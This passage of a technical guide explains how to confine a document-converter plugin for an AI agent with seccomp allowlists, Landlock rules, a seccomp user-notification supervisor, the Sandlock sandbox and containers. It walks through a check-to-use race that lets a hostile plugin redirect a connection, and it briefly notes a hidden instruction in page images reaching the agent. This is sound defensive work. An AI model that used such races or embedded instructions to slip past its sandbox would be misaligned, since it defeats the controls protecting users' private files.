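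To cover more of each program's behaviour, Kang and colleagues used a tool to run 167 official Docker images with different start-up options, and 71 of them under eight artificial workloads. In the 15 images selected for each comparison, the options revealed about 11% more system calls and the workloads 22% more. Of all 167 images, 51% made at least 5% more calls with the options, and 39% of the 71 did so under the workloads.

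Some of the missing calls were important. The database Redis can start and answer queries without `fsync` and `fdatasync`, which make the kernel write data to disk, but it fails to save data if a filter refuses those calls. Another option, which adds a small helper process to the container, prevents the container from starting unless the filter allows `setpgid` and `rt_sigtimedwait`.

The same tool measures how well a list covers the recorded runs. If *X* is the set of tested conditions, *C(x)* the calls made under condition *x*, and *A* the allowlist, the functionality score is

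*F(A)* = |{*x* ∈ *X* : *C(x)* ⊆ *A*}| / |*X*|

The tool scores a list by the share of tested conditions in which it includes every call needed. If one of ten conditions needs `fsync` and the list leaves it out, the score is 0.9. A score of 1 means only that the list fits the tests. The tool also calculates a security score, which is 1 minus one tenth of the highest severity (0 to 10) of any known kernel vulnerability associated with an allowed call. Because this score depends only on the worst call, removing twenty less dangerous ones doesn't change it.

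### Finding calls by static analysis

Static analysis examines the program file without running it, so it can find calls on paths that no test has reached. On x86-64, a tool finds each `syscall` instruction and works out which numbers the program could have placed in the `rax` register before it. If the preceding instruction loads the constant 257 into `rax`, the call is `openat`.

Real programs are harder to analyse. Many use a shared wrapper function that takes the system call number as an argument, and a simple tool then has to assume that the program could make every call the wrapper can make. Programs also call functions through addresses stored in memory. To avoid missing a call, the tool has to assume that each address could lead to many functions, including some that the program never reaches this way.

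*B-Side* (Thévenon, Nguetchouang et al., 2024) reduces the first problem by detecting wrappers and tracing the system call number back from the places that use them. For 557 program files from Debian, the tool found an average of 43 calls per program, compared with 271 for Chestnut and 95 for SysFilter, two older tools. The researchers found no missing calls in their validation tests but do not claim the lists are complete for every program.

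Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, analysed 100 C and C++ programs, including 80 common utilities such as `ls`. Their filters allowed an average of 87 of 335 system calls, and all 100 programs ran correctly. But the test runs used only 14 different calls per program on average, so they were a weak check on whether the other 73 belonged on the list or whether any needed calls were missing.

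The gap between 14 and 87 shows the main difficulty with both methods. The set of calls a program needs probably lies between the two lists. Zhan and colleagues try to narrow the gap with a kernel module. When a program makes one of the doubtful calls, the module checks whether the program reached that call by a plausible path through its own code. This added about 1% to running time, but the module replaces entries in the kernel's system call table, which is more intrusive than installing a seccomp filter.

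Confine, a tool from 2020, combined the two methods for containers by running each container to find out which programs started, then analysing those programs. The survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) reports that Confine disabled more than 145 calls across 150 Docker images. Kang and colleagues compared Confine with their recorder on the 54 images that all the tools in their test could handle. In about 80% of them, the recorder's list was shorter by more than 100 calls. A shorter list blocks more attacks, but the comparison doesn't measure how many of the missing calls a container would need under untested conditions.

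### Separate profiles for start-up and steady operation

A server often needs calls at start-up that it never uses again. For instance, nginx calls `listen` before it starts answering requests. A filter installed after that point can block the call until the process exits. Temporal system call specialization, a method from 2020, produced one list for a server's start-up and another for handling requests. According to Rossi and colleagues, the method required the source code and a modified compiler. *SYSPART* (2023) produces such filters for programs available only as compiled files.

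Rossi and colleagues divided the running time of their nine servers into four phases and used filters that could become stricter during the run but never looser. Compared with a single list for the whole run, these filters allowed 12% fewer system calls on average while a server waited for connections, and 21% fewer while it served a request. The stricter filter for the serving phase gave better protection against 17 of the 45 kernel vulnerabilities in their sample. It did not protect against one that attackers exploit through `write`, which every server needs.

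The SysComb tool changes a program's system call filters without modifying the program. It needs Linux 6.6 or later and administrator rights to start, and the developer has to specify where in the program each phase begins. In one test on Linux 6.8, a very short system call took 166 nanoseconds without a filter, 217 with an ordinary seccomp filter and 303 with SysComb.

Phases are less useful for the document converter because it starts the extractor for every document, so its filter has to keep allowing the calls that load a program and its libraries. SysXCHG, a 2023 research system, would solve this by having the kernel change filters each time a process loads a program, but it requires a modified kernel.

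The converter could instead start the extractor once and keep it running. Both processes could then install a stricter filter that refuses `execve` and `clone`. But an attacker who took over the extractor with one document could read every later document. For leases and salary lists, starting a new extractor for each document is probably better.

### A profile for the converter

Suppose a document converter is written in C on x86-64 and started in a container. Its author traces everything from the launch command onward, converts several ordinary documents and finds, say, 50 different system calls.

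The container software made 11 of these, including `mount`, `pivot_root` and `setuid`, to prepare the container before it installed the filter. The converter never uses them, so they don't belong on the list, and `mount` and `pivot_root` would be among the most dangerous entries on it. Removing all 11 leaves 39 calls. Kang and colleagues' recorder leaves out such setup calls by ignoring everything a container does before its filter takes effect.

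The author then runs the rare cases: a damaged PDF, a missing document, an output file that already exists, a full disk, a recognition service that doesn't respond, an extractor that hangs, and every permitted language code. These cases add seven calls to the list. `clock_nanosleep` lets the converter wait before retrying the service, and `kill` stops the hanging extractor. The C library uses `getpid`, `gettid` and `tgkill` to end a program after it detects corrupted memory. `rt_sigreturn` returns from a signal handler, and `restart_syscall` resumes a wait that a signal interrupted. Alhindi and Hallett describe a developer whose finished filter killed the test program because of `restart_syscall`, which appears nowhere in the program's code.

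Changing the language code may add no system calls. The library loads different language data, but it uses `openat`, `fstat` and `mmap`, which are already on the list. The author still has to test each language code, because the files are different and a restriction on files could block them.

The final list has 46 calls:

```json
{
  "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
  "defaultErrnoRet": 1,
  "architectures": ["SCMP_ARCH_X86_64"],
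  "syscalls": [
    { "names": [
        "access", "arch_prctl", "brk", "clock_nanosleep", "close",
        "connect", "dup2", "execve", "exit_group", "fcntl", "fstat",
        "futex", "getpid", "getrandom", "getsockopt", "gettid", "kill",
        "lseek", "mmap", "mprotect", "munmap", "newfstatat", "pipe2",
        "poll", "pread64", "prlimit64", "read", "recvfrom",
        "restart_syscall", "rseq", "rt_sigaction", "rt_sigprocmask",
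        "rt_sigreturn", "seccomp", "sendmmsg", "sendto",
        "set_robust_list", "set_tid_address", "setsockopt", "tgkill",
        "wait4", "write"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW" },
    { "names": ["openat"], "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
      "args": [{ "index": 2, "value": 579, "valueTwo": 0,
                 "op": "SCMP_CMP_MASKED_EQ" }] },
    { "names": ["openat"], "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
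      "args": [{ "index": 2, "value": 707, "valueTwo": 193,
                 "op": "SCMP_CMP_MASKED_EQ" }] },
    { "names": ["socket"], "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
      "args": [{ "index": 0, "value": 2, "op": "SCMP_CMP_EQ" }] },
    { "names": ["socket"], "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
      "args": [{ "index": 0, "value": 10, "op": "SCMP_CMP_EQ" }] },
    { "names": ["clone"], "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
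      "args": [{ "index": 0, "value": 2114060288, "valueTwo": 0,
                 "op": "SCMP_CMP_MASKED_EQ" }] },
    { "names": ["ioctl"], "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
      "args": [{ "index": 1, "value": 21531, "op": "SCMP_CMP_EQ" }] },
    { "names": ["clone3", "openat2"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO", "errnoRet": 38 },
    { "names": ["bpf", "init_module", "mount", "ptrace"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_KILL_PROCESS" }
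  ]
}
```

A masked comparison checks only the argument bits selected by `value` against `valueTwo`. The first `openat` rule allows opening files only for reading. The second allows writing only if the call creates a new file and does not set `O_TRUNC`. The standard C function `fopen` sets `O_TRUNC` even when creating a new file, so the converter has to call `open` itself with the right flags. The `clone` rule blocks calls that create new namespaces. `ioctl` sends commands to devices and sockets, and Zhan and colleagues connected it with 29 known kernel vulnerabilities, more than any other call they list. The profile allows only the `ioctl` command that returns how much data is waiting to be read, which some name-lookup code uses.

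The list includes `seccomp` so that the extractor can install its own stricter filter, and the operator also has to set `no_new_privs`. Some versions of the container software may need a few more calls between installing the filter and loading the converter, and the operator can only find out by starting the container.

Blocking a seemingly harmless system call can stop an exploit. Kang and colleagues tested an exploit for Dirty COW, a kernel vulnerability that let a program write to files it was only allowed to read. The exploit needed `madvise`, which gives the kernel advice about memory and is allowed by Docker's default profile. The researchers' recorder left `madvise` out of the profiles for 22 of 71 images, which never used it, and the exploit failed under such a profile. The converter's profile also leaves it out.

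### Lists that are too tight or too loose

If the list omits a system call the plugin needs, the plugin may crash immediately or fail only in rare cases. It may also keep running but work more slowly or skip part of its task. Errors often appear after an update because a new version of a library can use different system calls for the same work.

The error code that the filter returns for a blocked call affects how a library responds. `EPERM` (error 1) means that the kernel has refused permission, and most libraries report it as a failure. After `ENOSYS` (error 38), many libraries try an older call instead. containerd relies on this fallback when it blocks `clone3` with `ENOSYS` in containers without `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. If the filter returned `EPERM`, the library might not try the older call, and the converter would then be unable to start its extractor.

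A sample profile in the Kubernetes documentation returns `ENOSYS` for every call that isn't on its list. This prevents some failures but can make problems harder to find, because a library may silently switch to a slower method or report that the kernel is too old. The converter's profile uses `ENOSYS` only for calls with a known older substitute and `EPERM` for most others.

Killing the process makes errors obvious, which is useful in testing. In production, one call missing from the list would end the converter in the middle of a document, so the profile kills the process only for four calls that no version of the converter could have a reason to make. Killing the whole process requires `SCMP_ACT_KILL_PROCESS`, because `SCMP_ACT_KILL` ends only the thread that made the call.

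A profile can also fail on a different processor. Linux on 64-bit ARM has no `access`, `dup2` or `poll`, so programs use `faccessat`, `dup3` and `ppoll` instead. A different C library can cause the same problem even on the same processor. musl, the C library used by Alpine Linux, writes ordinary program output with `writev`, which the converter's profile does not allow. One developer in Alhindi and Hallett's study tried to prepare for such differences by permitting every variant he could find, which brought his list to 22 calls. Keeping a separate, tested profile for each combination of processor and library takes more work but permits fewer calls.

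A list that allows unnecessary calls causes no problems in normal use. The two developers who copied 15 unnecessary calls had working programs. A profile's author can look for such entries by comparing the profile with recordings and asking what each unused call is for. Some will be needed only in rare cases, so the author should note the reason beside each one.

### Shells, interpreters and model-written code

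These methods work best for a compiled program with a fixed task. When a plugin is written in Python, the Python interpreter makes the system calls. Analysing the interpreter's file finds the calls that any Python script might make, and a recording covers only the scripts that ran. *From Hypervisor to Container* reports that static methods remain weak for interpreted languages and for libraries that a program loads while running. Rossi and colleagues' phase filters don't work directly with interpreted languages either, because the boundaries between phases are in the script.

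In their study, Kang and colleagues excluded images that contain only an operating system or a language such as Python. They assume that nobody can usefully shorten the list for such an image, because it has no particular task until somebody adds an application. A plugin that runs shell commands or code written by a language model has a similar problem because its task changes with every tool call. One command unpacks an archive, the next compiles a program, and another deletes temporary files, so the profile has to allow every system call that any of them needs.

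Under such a broad list, harmful code makes much the same system calls as useful code. A script that adds up the columns of a spreadsheet and one that copies the user's login keys into a public folder both open a file, read it and write a result. The filter can still block `mount`, `bpf` and the loading of kernel modules, which protects the kernel from some attacks.

Running the converter as its own server, separate from any such tool, keeps its list of allowed system calls short. Starting the extractor through a shell would lengthen the list, because it would also have to include the shell's calls.

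### New system calls after a kernel update

A profile can also be a denylist, which permits every call it does not name. When the kernel gains new calls, an allowlist blocks them until somebody adds them, while a denylist permits them immediately. For example, a denylist from 2018 that forbade `socket` would not have stopped a program from opening sockets through io_uring, which arrived the following year. All six developers with a working filter in Alhindi and Hallett's study chose an allowlist, and one of them said that a denylist could work now but would not keep working.

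An allowlist needs maintenance because libraries start to use new calls. The containerd developers add new calls to their default list by hand, and comments in the source record the kernel version that introduced each recent addition, such as `cachestat` in Linux 6.5, `mseal` in 6.10 and `getxattrat` in 6.13. A plugin that uses `RuntimeDefault` may therefore gain permissions when the operator updates the container software, even if nobody has changed the plugin or its settings.

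The converter's own profile stays the same until its author edits it. A new kernel alone should rarely break it, because Linux normally keeps old calls working. New versions of the C library, the extractor or the container software are more likely to break it. After each of these updates, the author should repeat the full set of recordings, including the rare cases, and find out why the plugin makes any new call before adding it to the list.

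## Restricting files and network destinations

The converter's permission statement lets it read documents in `/work/in`, create files in `/work/out` and connect to one host, `ocr.example.com`. Its seccomp profile can't enforce any of these limits, because the paths and addresses are in memory that a filter can't read.

Linux has two mechanisms that can restrict files and network destinations without administrator rights. Landlock, a security module in the kernel, restricts a process to certain directories and network ports. Seccomp user notification passes chosen system calls to a supervisor process, which can read the destination address and make the connection itself. Landlock can enforce most of the converter's file rules, but restricting connections by host requires the supervisor.

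### How a process restricts itself with Landlock

Like other Linux security modules, Landlock checks an operation after the kernel has identified the file or port involved. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes how a process gives up access in three system calls:

1. `landlock_create_ruleset` creates a set of rules and lists the kinds of action it handles, such as reading files or connecting by TCP. Landlock denies every handled action unless a rule allows it. With one exception, it ignores actions that aren't on the list.
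2. `landlock_add_rule` adds a permission. A file rule names a directory or a single file and the actions allowed there. A network rule names a port.
3. `landlock_restrict_self` applies the rules to the calling thread and to every process and thread it later creates.

The exception is moving or linking a file into a different directory, which every ruleset denies unless a rule allows it. As with seccomp, an ordinary process must set `no_new_privs` before applying a ruleset, and it can't remove the rules afterwards. It can add more rulesets, up to 16 layers in total, and an action must pass all of them.

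When the converter opens `/work/in/lease.pdf`, the kernel finds the file, then looks for rules on the file itself and on each directory above it. If one of those rules allows reading, the layer allows the call. A second thread can't defeat this check by changing the path in memory, because the kernel has already read it. If `lease.pdf` is a symbolic link to a login key, the kernel follows the link and checks the key's real location, where no rule allows reading. A hard link, which is a second name for the same file, would let the converter read the key through `/work/in`, so the operator has to control which programs can create files there.

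Landlock doesn't restrict reading or writing through descriptors that the process opened before the rules took effect.

### Rules for the converter and the extractor

A process under Landlock file rules can't mount file systems, and the container software has to mount them while it prepares the container. So a small launcher inside the finished container can apply the rules and then load the converter. The seccomp profile must also allow the three Landlock calls, which brings its list from 46 calls to 49.

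Containers commonly use OverlayFS, a file system that combines several directories into one. Landlock treats the combined directory and its components as separate, so the rules have to name the paths that the converter will use inside the container. For the converter, they could be:

| File, directory or port | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| `/work/in` | Read files |
| `/work/out` | Create, write and truncate regular files |
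| Program files of the converter and extractor, and the system's program loader | Read and execute |
| Libraries, name-lookup settings and certificates | Read files |
| TCP port 443 | Connect |
| TCP and UDP port 53 | Connect and send, for name lookups |
| UDP port 0 | Bind, so that the kernel can choose a local port for name lookups |

The ruleset should handle all other file actions without allowing them, so that the converter can't delete or rename files or create devices.

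The Landlock rule for `/work/out` permits writing to any file in that directory, including existing ones. The seccomp profile allows opening a file for writing only if the call creates it. Together with Landlock's restriction on where the converter can write, this enforces all of clause 4 except the limit of one new file per call. Salaün strongly recommends granting the rights to write and truncate (shorten) files together or not at all, since they overlap in unexpected ways. The seccomp profile contains no call that the converter could use to truncate an existing file.

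Landlock can also limit which programs `execve` runs, which helps because a seccomp filter cannot allow the call only once, to load the extractor. Just before the child process loads the extractor, the converter can add a second ruleset there. This ruleset lets the process execute only the extractor and the program loader, read the extractor's libraries, and use no TCP or UDP port. The extractor receives the lease as an open descriptor, so it needs no access to `/work/in`. A second seccomp filter, added at the same point, can refuse the extractor's `socket` calls.

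Landlock also has two restrictions on communication between processes, called scopes. One limits which processes a program can signal, for example to interrupt or stop them. The converter's profile allows `kill` so that the converter can stop a hanging extractor, but without this scope it could also stop the user's other programs. With the scope, it can signal only processes under the same ruleset or a further ruleset added within it, such as the extractor.

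The other scope covers abstract Unix sockets, which are local connection points that have a name but no file. Scopes allow no exceptions. An ordinary file right controls local sockets that have a file, so a rule can let a plugin reach one harmless local service without giving it access to the rest. The converter needs no local services, and its profile already blocks local sockets.

### Kernel versions and missing features

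Landlock's interface has numbered ABI versions. Linux man-pages' *landlock(7)* matches the first eight to kernel releases. The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.1 lists the access right for Unix sockets that have a file path, and a July message in the Linux kernel mailing list's *Landlock* thread confirms that kernel 7.2 includes ABI version 10.

| ABI | Linux | What it added |
|---|---|---|
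| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and removing files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Moving and linking files between directories |
| 3 | 6.2 | Truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | Commands to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals and abstract sockets |
| 7 | 6.15 | Control over logging |
| 8 | 7.0 | Applying rules to all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Local sockets that have a file |
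| 10 | 7.2 | UDP ports |

Salaün's documentation, dated October 2026, also describes version 11, which combines setting `no_new_privs` with applying the rules, and version 12, which restricts capabilities and the use of new namespaces. Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More* reports that Linux 7.3 came out the same month with additional Landlock features. A launcher should query the kernel for its ABI version instead of inferring it from the release number, because distributions often add newer features to older kernels and an administrator can leave Landlock disabled at boot.

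Salaün advises developers to use whatever features the kernel offers. His example program drops unsupported restrictions and continues even if Landlock is missing. This makes sense for a trusted program that limits the damage from its own bugs, since some protection is better than none, but it is the wrong choice for an untrusted plugin. On Linux 6.6, for example, a launcher written this way would silently start the converter without any port restrictions. The converter's launcher should refuse to start the plugin if a required restriction is unavailable.

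### What Landlock does not cover

Landlock can restrict which ports a process connects to, but not which hosts. An example in the Linux kernel documentation allows HTTPS connections by naming TCP port 443, and the rule has no field for an address. An attacker can run a server on port 443, so a malicious converter could send the lease there. The rule for port 53 has the same weakness. Before version 10, Landlock didn't restrict UDP.

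The rules also cover all of `/work/in`, including the salary list. If the launcher started a new converter for each tool call, it could limit that converter's read access to the file named in the call. A converter that keeps running between calls needs access to every document it might receive.

According to Salaün, Landlock can't yet restrict some file operations, such as reading a file's size and dates or changing its permissions or owner. The converter's seccomp profile blocks the calls that would change these properties. But it allows `newfstatat` and `access`, so a malicious converter could find out whether a login key exists and when the user last changed it. A container that doesn't include the user's home directory prevents this.

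The kernel code that enforces these rules can also have bugs. In July 2026, Linux kernel developers fixed a bug that let a program make a TCP connection without passing Landlock's check. The bug had existed since Landlock introduced TCP rules, so an unpatched kernel whose ABI version supports those rules might still have it.

AppArmor and SELinux are security modules that an administrator configures for the whole machine. An AppArmor profile applies to a program and lists the paths it may use. SELinux gives each process and file a label, and its policy determines which labels may interact, so renaming a file doesn't change who can read it. Both can control some operations that Landlock can't, such as reading a file's attributes. But installing their policies normally requires administrator rights, while a plugin's launcher can apply Landlock as an ordinary user. A machine can use Landlock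 alongside either of them, and an action is then allowed only if every active module permits it.

### Passing a system call to a supervisor

To restrict the converter to one host, its filter can return `SECCOMP_RET_USER_NOTIF` for `connect`. The process that installs this filter gets a file descriptor for notifications and passes it to the supervisor. When the converter calls `connect`, the kernel suspends the calling thread and makes a notification available through that descriptor. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the notification contains the thread's ID, a number that identifies the request, and the same record that the filter received.

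The record still contains only a pointer to the address. If the supervisor has sufficient rights, it can read the address from the calling thread's memory by opening `/proc/<thread>/mem`. It can then return an error, carry out the operation itself and return the result, or tell the kernel to continue with the original call.

Suppose the recognition service has the address 192.0.2.10, and an attacker controls both the converter and a server at 203.0.113.66. An unsafe supervisor works like this:

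1. One thread of the converter calls `connect` on socket 7, with a pointer to a structure containing 192.0.2.10 and port 443. The kernel suspends this thread.
2. The supervisor reads the structure and finds that the address is on its list.
3. A second thread, still running, changes the address in the structure to 203.0.113.66.
4. The supervisor tells the kernel to continue. The kernel reads the structure again and connects socket 7 to the attacker's server.

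The supervisor would log an approved connection to 192.0.2.10. This is a check-to-use race, and making the supervisor faster would only give the attacker less time.

A safe supervisor starts from the same suspended call:

1. It copies the 16-byte structure into its own memory and asks the kernel whether the call is still waiting.
2. It compares its copy with the list of allowed destinations. If the address isn't there, it returns an error.
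3. It uses `pidfd_getfd` to get its own descriptor for the converter's socket.
4. It calls `connect` on that descriptor, using its copy of the address.
5. It sends the result to the kernel, which returns it to the converter without running the original `connect`.

Both descriptors refer to the same socket, so socket 7 is now connected to 192.0.2.10. The second thread can still change the structure in the converter's memory, but neither the supervisor nor the kernel reads it again. If the second thread assigns number 7 to a different socket before step 3, the supervisor will connect that socket instead, but still only to the approved address.

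The check in step 1 prevents two mistakes. If the suspended thread ends, Linux can reuse its ID, and the supervisor might read the memory of an unrelated process. If a signal interrupts the call, the thread can continue and store other data at the same address. The manual therefore requires a check after each read from the converter's memory and before any use of the data. The supervisor must also expect an interruption while its own `connect` is waiting for a slow server.

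A supervisor can handle `openat` in a similar way. It opens the file itself and uses `SECCOMP_IOCTL_NOTIF_ADDFD` to add the new descriptor to the converter's table. If the supervisor had the name of the document in the current tool call, it could open the lease and refuse the salary list. But it would have to resolve relative paths and links exactly as the kernel would for the converter, and any difference could expose the wrong file. Starting a new converter for each call is simpler.

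### The manual's warning

The Linux man-pages warn that user notification "must not be used to make security policy decisions" because of the race in the unsafe example. They permit a supervisor to continue a call only if another mechanism would stop it after an attacker changed the arguments. In the example, Landlock could restrict the changed connection to port 443, but it wouldn't stop the connection to the attacker's server.

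The safe version avoids this race because the original call never continues. The Linux kernel documentation supports this approach, advising a supervisor to copy all the arguments into its own memory before making a decision. It also warns that a recent option for restarting interrupted calls doesn't preserve the arguments, so the supervisor has to recheck a restarted call from the beginning.

The manual's warning is too broad if it rules out supervisors that work this way, but it is correct for any call that continues. A supervisor that avoids the race can still have other faults. Tal Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) contains the classic list of faults in tools that intercept system calls. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) mentions argument races and indirect paths from that list. An indirect path is another way to get the same result. For example, the converter can send data to an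 address with `sendto` or `sendmmsg` without calling `connect`, so a supervisor has to handle those calls too.

Salaün also warns that a supervisor can track the system's state inaccurately or copy the kernel's logic incorrectly, and so decide differently from the kernel. When the supervisor calls `connect`, the kernel applies the supervisor's Landlock rules, which may be looser than the converter's. A mistake in the supervisor could therefore allow a connection that the converter's rules would have blocked.

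The manual adds that a process can bypass the supervisor if it can install a new filter whose action takes precedence over notification. The converter's profile allows `seccomp` so that the extractor can restrict itself, but every action that takes precedence either skips the call or kills the thread or process. A malicious converter could use these actions to hide an attempted connection from the supervisor, but not to make the connection.

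### Sandlock's fixed rules and run-time decisions

Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng presented in May 2026, is an open-source sandbox for code run by AI agents. It combines Landlock, seccomp filters and a supervisor. It has about 7,000 lines of Rust and needs no administrator rights or container image.

Sandlock applies each rule at the earliest point where it can do so reliably. It uses Landlock or an ordinary filter for rules that can be decided before the program starts. The supervisor handles only decisions that depend on what the program does while running, such as which destination it connects to. If neither method can enforce a rule without a race condition, Sandlock blocks the operation. It won't start with a version of Landlock's interface older than 6.

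Sandlock would use Landlock to enforce the converter's access rules for `/work/in` and `/work/out`. It would look up `ocr.example.com` once, at the start, and the supervisor would check every connection against that address for the rest of the run, so a later change to the DNS records couldn't redirect the converter. If the service moved to another address, the converter would probably fail until someone restarted it. The converter could also reach any other websites that shared the address.

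More detailed rules can limit the method, host and path of a web request. Sandlock enforces them by redirecting the connection to a local proxy. For HTTPS, this works only if the plugin trusts a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic.

The safe method doesn't work for `execve` because a supervisor can't load a program into another process on its behalf, so the original call has to continue. Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that could change the arguments, and it refuses the call if it can't freeze them. The host application can then inspect the arguments and tighten the sandbox, for instance by cutting off the network before an untrusted program starts. Wang and Zheng don't treat this inspection as a barrier, since an attacker can rename a forbidden program.

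Sandlock's ordinary filter blocks a list of dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover, and sends some others to the supervisor. The converter's operator could add the converter's own allowlist as a second filter.

The supervisor can also redirect a program's file changes to a separate area, where the user can review them before accepting or discarding them. It limits memory and the number of processes by counting the program's requests. Wang and Zheng consider these limits sufficient to prevent accidental overuse, but recommend cgroups, the kernel's own resource controls, against deliberate attacks.

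### Different rights for each tool and stage

With Sandlock, an MCP server that offers several tools can run each tool call in a child process that has only that tool's permissions. One tool could then have access to private files and another to the network.

Sandlock can also connect several restricted programs with pipes. In Wang and Zheng's example, the first program reads a private file and passes its contents to a second, which converts the text to capital letters. Even if an attacker takes control of the second program, it can't open the private directory.

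The converter could use the same structure. Its first stage would read the lease and run the extractor without network access. The second would receive the page images, hold the API key and contact the recognition service, but it couldn't open documents. An attacker who exploited the extractor couldn't read the key or connect to another server.

Such an attacker could still choose what the first stage sends through the pipe. Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock restricts what each stage can do, but doesn't check the data passed between stages. If the page images contained a hidden instruction to the agent, the second stage would process them as usual. The plugin's author also has to divide the work sensibly, since Sandlock doesn't check whether a stage has more rights than it needs.

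### Sandlock's tests

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of whether Sandlock enforces its rules, and all ten gave the expected result:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Read a file outside the allowed directories, then one inside | Denied, then allowed |
| Write a file outside the allowed directories, then one inside | Denied, then allowed |
| Connect to a host that isn't on the list, then to one that is | Refused, then allowed |
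| Read a private directory from a stage without access, then from one with access | Denied, then allowed |
| Create more processes than the limit of four | Error |
| Use more memory than the limit of 64 MB | Process ended |

These checks cover the main types of rule. They don't include attacks such as changing an address while the supervisor is checking it, so they provide little evidence about how well Sandlock would withstand a determined attacker.

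Wang and Zheng also measured its speed on one workstation with a six-core AMD processor and Linux 6.18. Starting a very small program took about 5 milliseconds longer with Sandlock, for a total of about 6 milliseconds. Docker took roughly 44 times as long. They then tested the database Redis with 50 clients and 100,000 requests, and timed 256-byte messages sent back and forth between two sandboxed programs:

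| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 24% lower than without a sandbox |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 24% lower than without a sandbox |
| Time within which Redis answered 99% of requests | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About three times as long |
| Median round trip for 256 bytes | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The Redis results with and without Sandlock differ by no more than the normal variation between runs. But Redis rarely needed the supervisor during this test, so the results mostly measure the effect of Sandlock's fixed rules. In the message test, every send went through the supervisor, and the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The slowest 1% of round trips took at least 114 microseconds with Sandlock, compared with 33 without it. At the median, Sandlock would add about 35 milliseconds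 per thousand round trips, which matters little for a converter that spends seconds waiting for a remote service.

Sandlock can also prepare a program once, then create many restricted copies of it. It made 1,000 copies in about 530 milliseconds, and would have been about 30% faster without the feature that lets the host application inspect system calls. Python, Node.js, `make` and `pytest` ran unchanged once they had access to their temporary directories. Wang and Zheng haven't yet tested a wide range of other tools.

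Sandlock's developers ran all these tests themselves on a single machine, so other users may get different results. They also say that Sandlock does not protect against attacks on the kernel, and they recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, for computers shared by hostile users.

### Sandboxes in agent products

Some coding agents had sandboxes built from similar parts by the end of 2025. On Linux, OpenAI's Codex command-line agent used Landlock and seccomp. Anthropic's Claude Code used bubblewrap, a small program that gives a command a restricted view of the file system and can also apply a seccomp filter. Claude Code sent the command's network requests through a proxy outside the sandbox.

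These arrangements can change between versions, so users should check the documentation for their installed version. They should also check which programs the sandbox covers, because both products' sandboxes are meant mainly for commands that the agent runs in a shell. An MCP server such as the converter may start separately, with all the user's permissions.

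## Choosing a container, a user-space kernel or a virtual machine

Seccomp, Landlock and a supervisor restrict what the converter plugin can request from the Linux kernel, but allowed requests still go to the same kernel that runs the user's other programs. A container adds restrictions but still shares that kernel. A user-space kernel such as gVisor handles the plugin's system calls in a separate process, and a virtual machine gives the plugin its own complete kernel. These stronger boundaries usually increase start-up time or memory use, and some programs don't run behind them.

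### What a container consists of

A Linux container is a combination of several kernel features, not a single kernel object. Docker and containerd start most containers with runc, which sets up these features and then loads the plugin.

Namespaces limit what a process can see. In a mount namespace, the converter finds only the directories that runc has put there, such as its program files, `/work/in` and `/work/out`, so it has no path to the user's login keys. A process namespace hides every process except the converter and its extractor. A network namespace gives the converter separate network interfaces, so it can't reach services that listen only on the host's own address, 127.0.0.1, although it can still contact the internet. A user namespace translates identities, so a process can be the administrator inside the container and an ordinary user outside it. Docker doesn't use a user namespace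 unless the operator configures it.

Control groups, or cgroups, limit the resources a group of processes can use. Suppose a 40 KB PDF unpacks into a page image of several gigabytes. If the converter's container has a memory limit of 512 MB, the kernel kills a process in the container when the limit is reached, and the user's other programs keep running. A limit on the number of processes stops an extractor from endlessly starting copies of itself.

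Limits on processor time are less exact. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (Khan, 2026) reports tests of a container limited to half a processor (50%). Average use was 60.5% on a cloud machine with an SSD and 48.2% on one with a hard disk. On Docker Desktop for macOS, which runs containers inside a virtual machine, the average was 71.6% and some readings reached 247%. Such a limit can probably keep a runaway converter from taking over the machine, but an operator shouldn't expect it to hold at every moment.

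Capabilities determine which of root's privileges a process has. The converter needs none of the 14 that Docker grants by default. One of them, `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE`, lets a process ignore file permissions. If the converter ran as root and kept this capability, it could read a document in `/work/in` even if the owner had blocked other users from reading it.

A Docker command for the converter could look like this:

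```
docker run --rm -i \
  --user 10001:10001 --cap-drop=ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --security-opt seccomp=converter.json \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=64m \
  --memory=512m --cpus=1 --pids-limit=32 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/convert/in,dst=/work/in,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/convert/out,dst=/work/out \
  converter:1.4
```

The `-i` option keeps standard input open for tool calls. User 10001 has no special rights and needs permission to read the first directory and write to the second. `--read-only` prevents a hostile converter from changing its own program files for later runs. Red Hat also recommends running MCP servers as an ordinary user, with no capabilities and a read-only file system.

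### The kernel that containers share

Every system call that the converter's profile allows runs in the host's kernel, which has full control of the machine. Namespaces and cgroups are part of that kernel, so a flaw in it can defeat them too. *Aquifer* (2026) says that large cloud services run customers' code in small virtual machines because one kernel vulnerability could otherwise compromise every customer on a server.

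Containers can also slow each other down even when the software has no flaw. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) describes a test in which one program repeatedly requested memory for 80 minutes while up to seven neighbours put load on the same machine. In ordinary containers and under gVisor, the program slowed as more neighbours started, because they all waited for the same locks in the host's kernel. Under Firecracker, the neighbours did not slow the program once its virtual machine had obtained its memory.

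### One request to open a file

The three boundaries differ most clearly in what happens when the converter calls `openat` for `/work/in/lease.pdf`.

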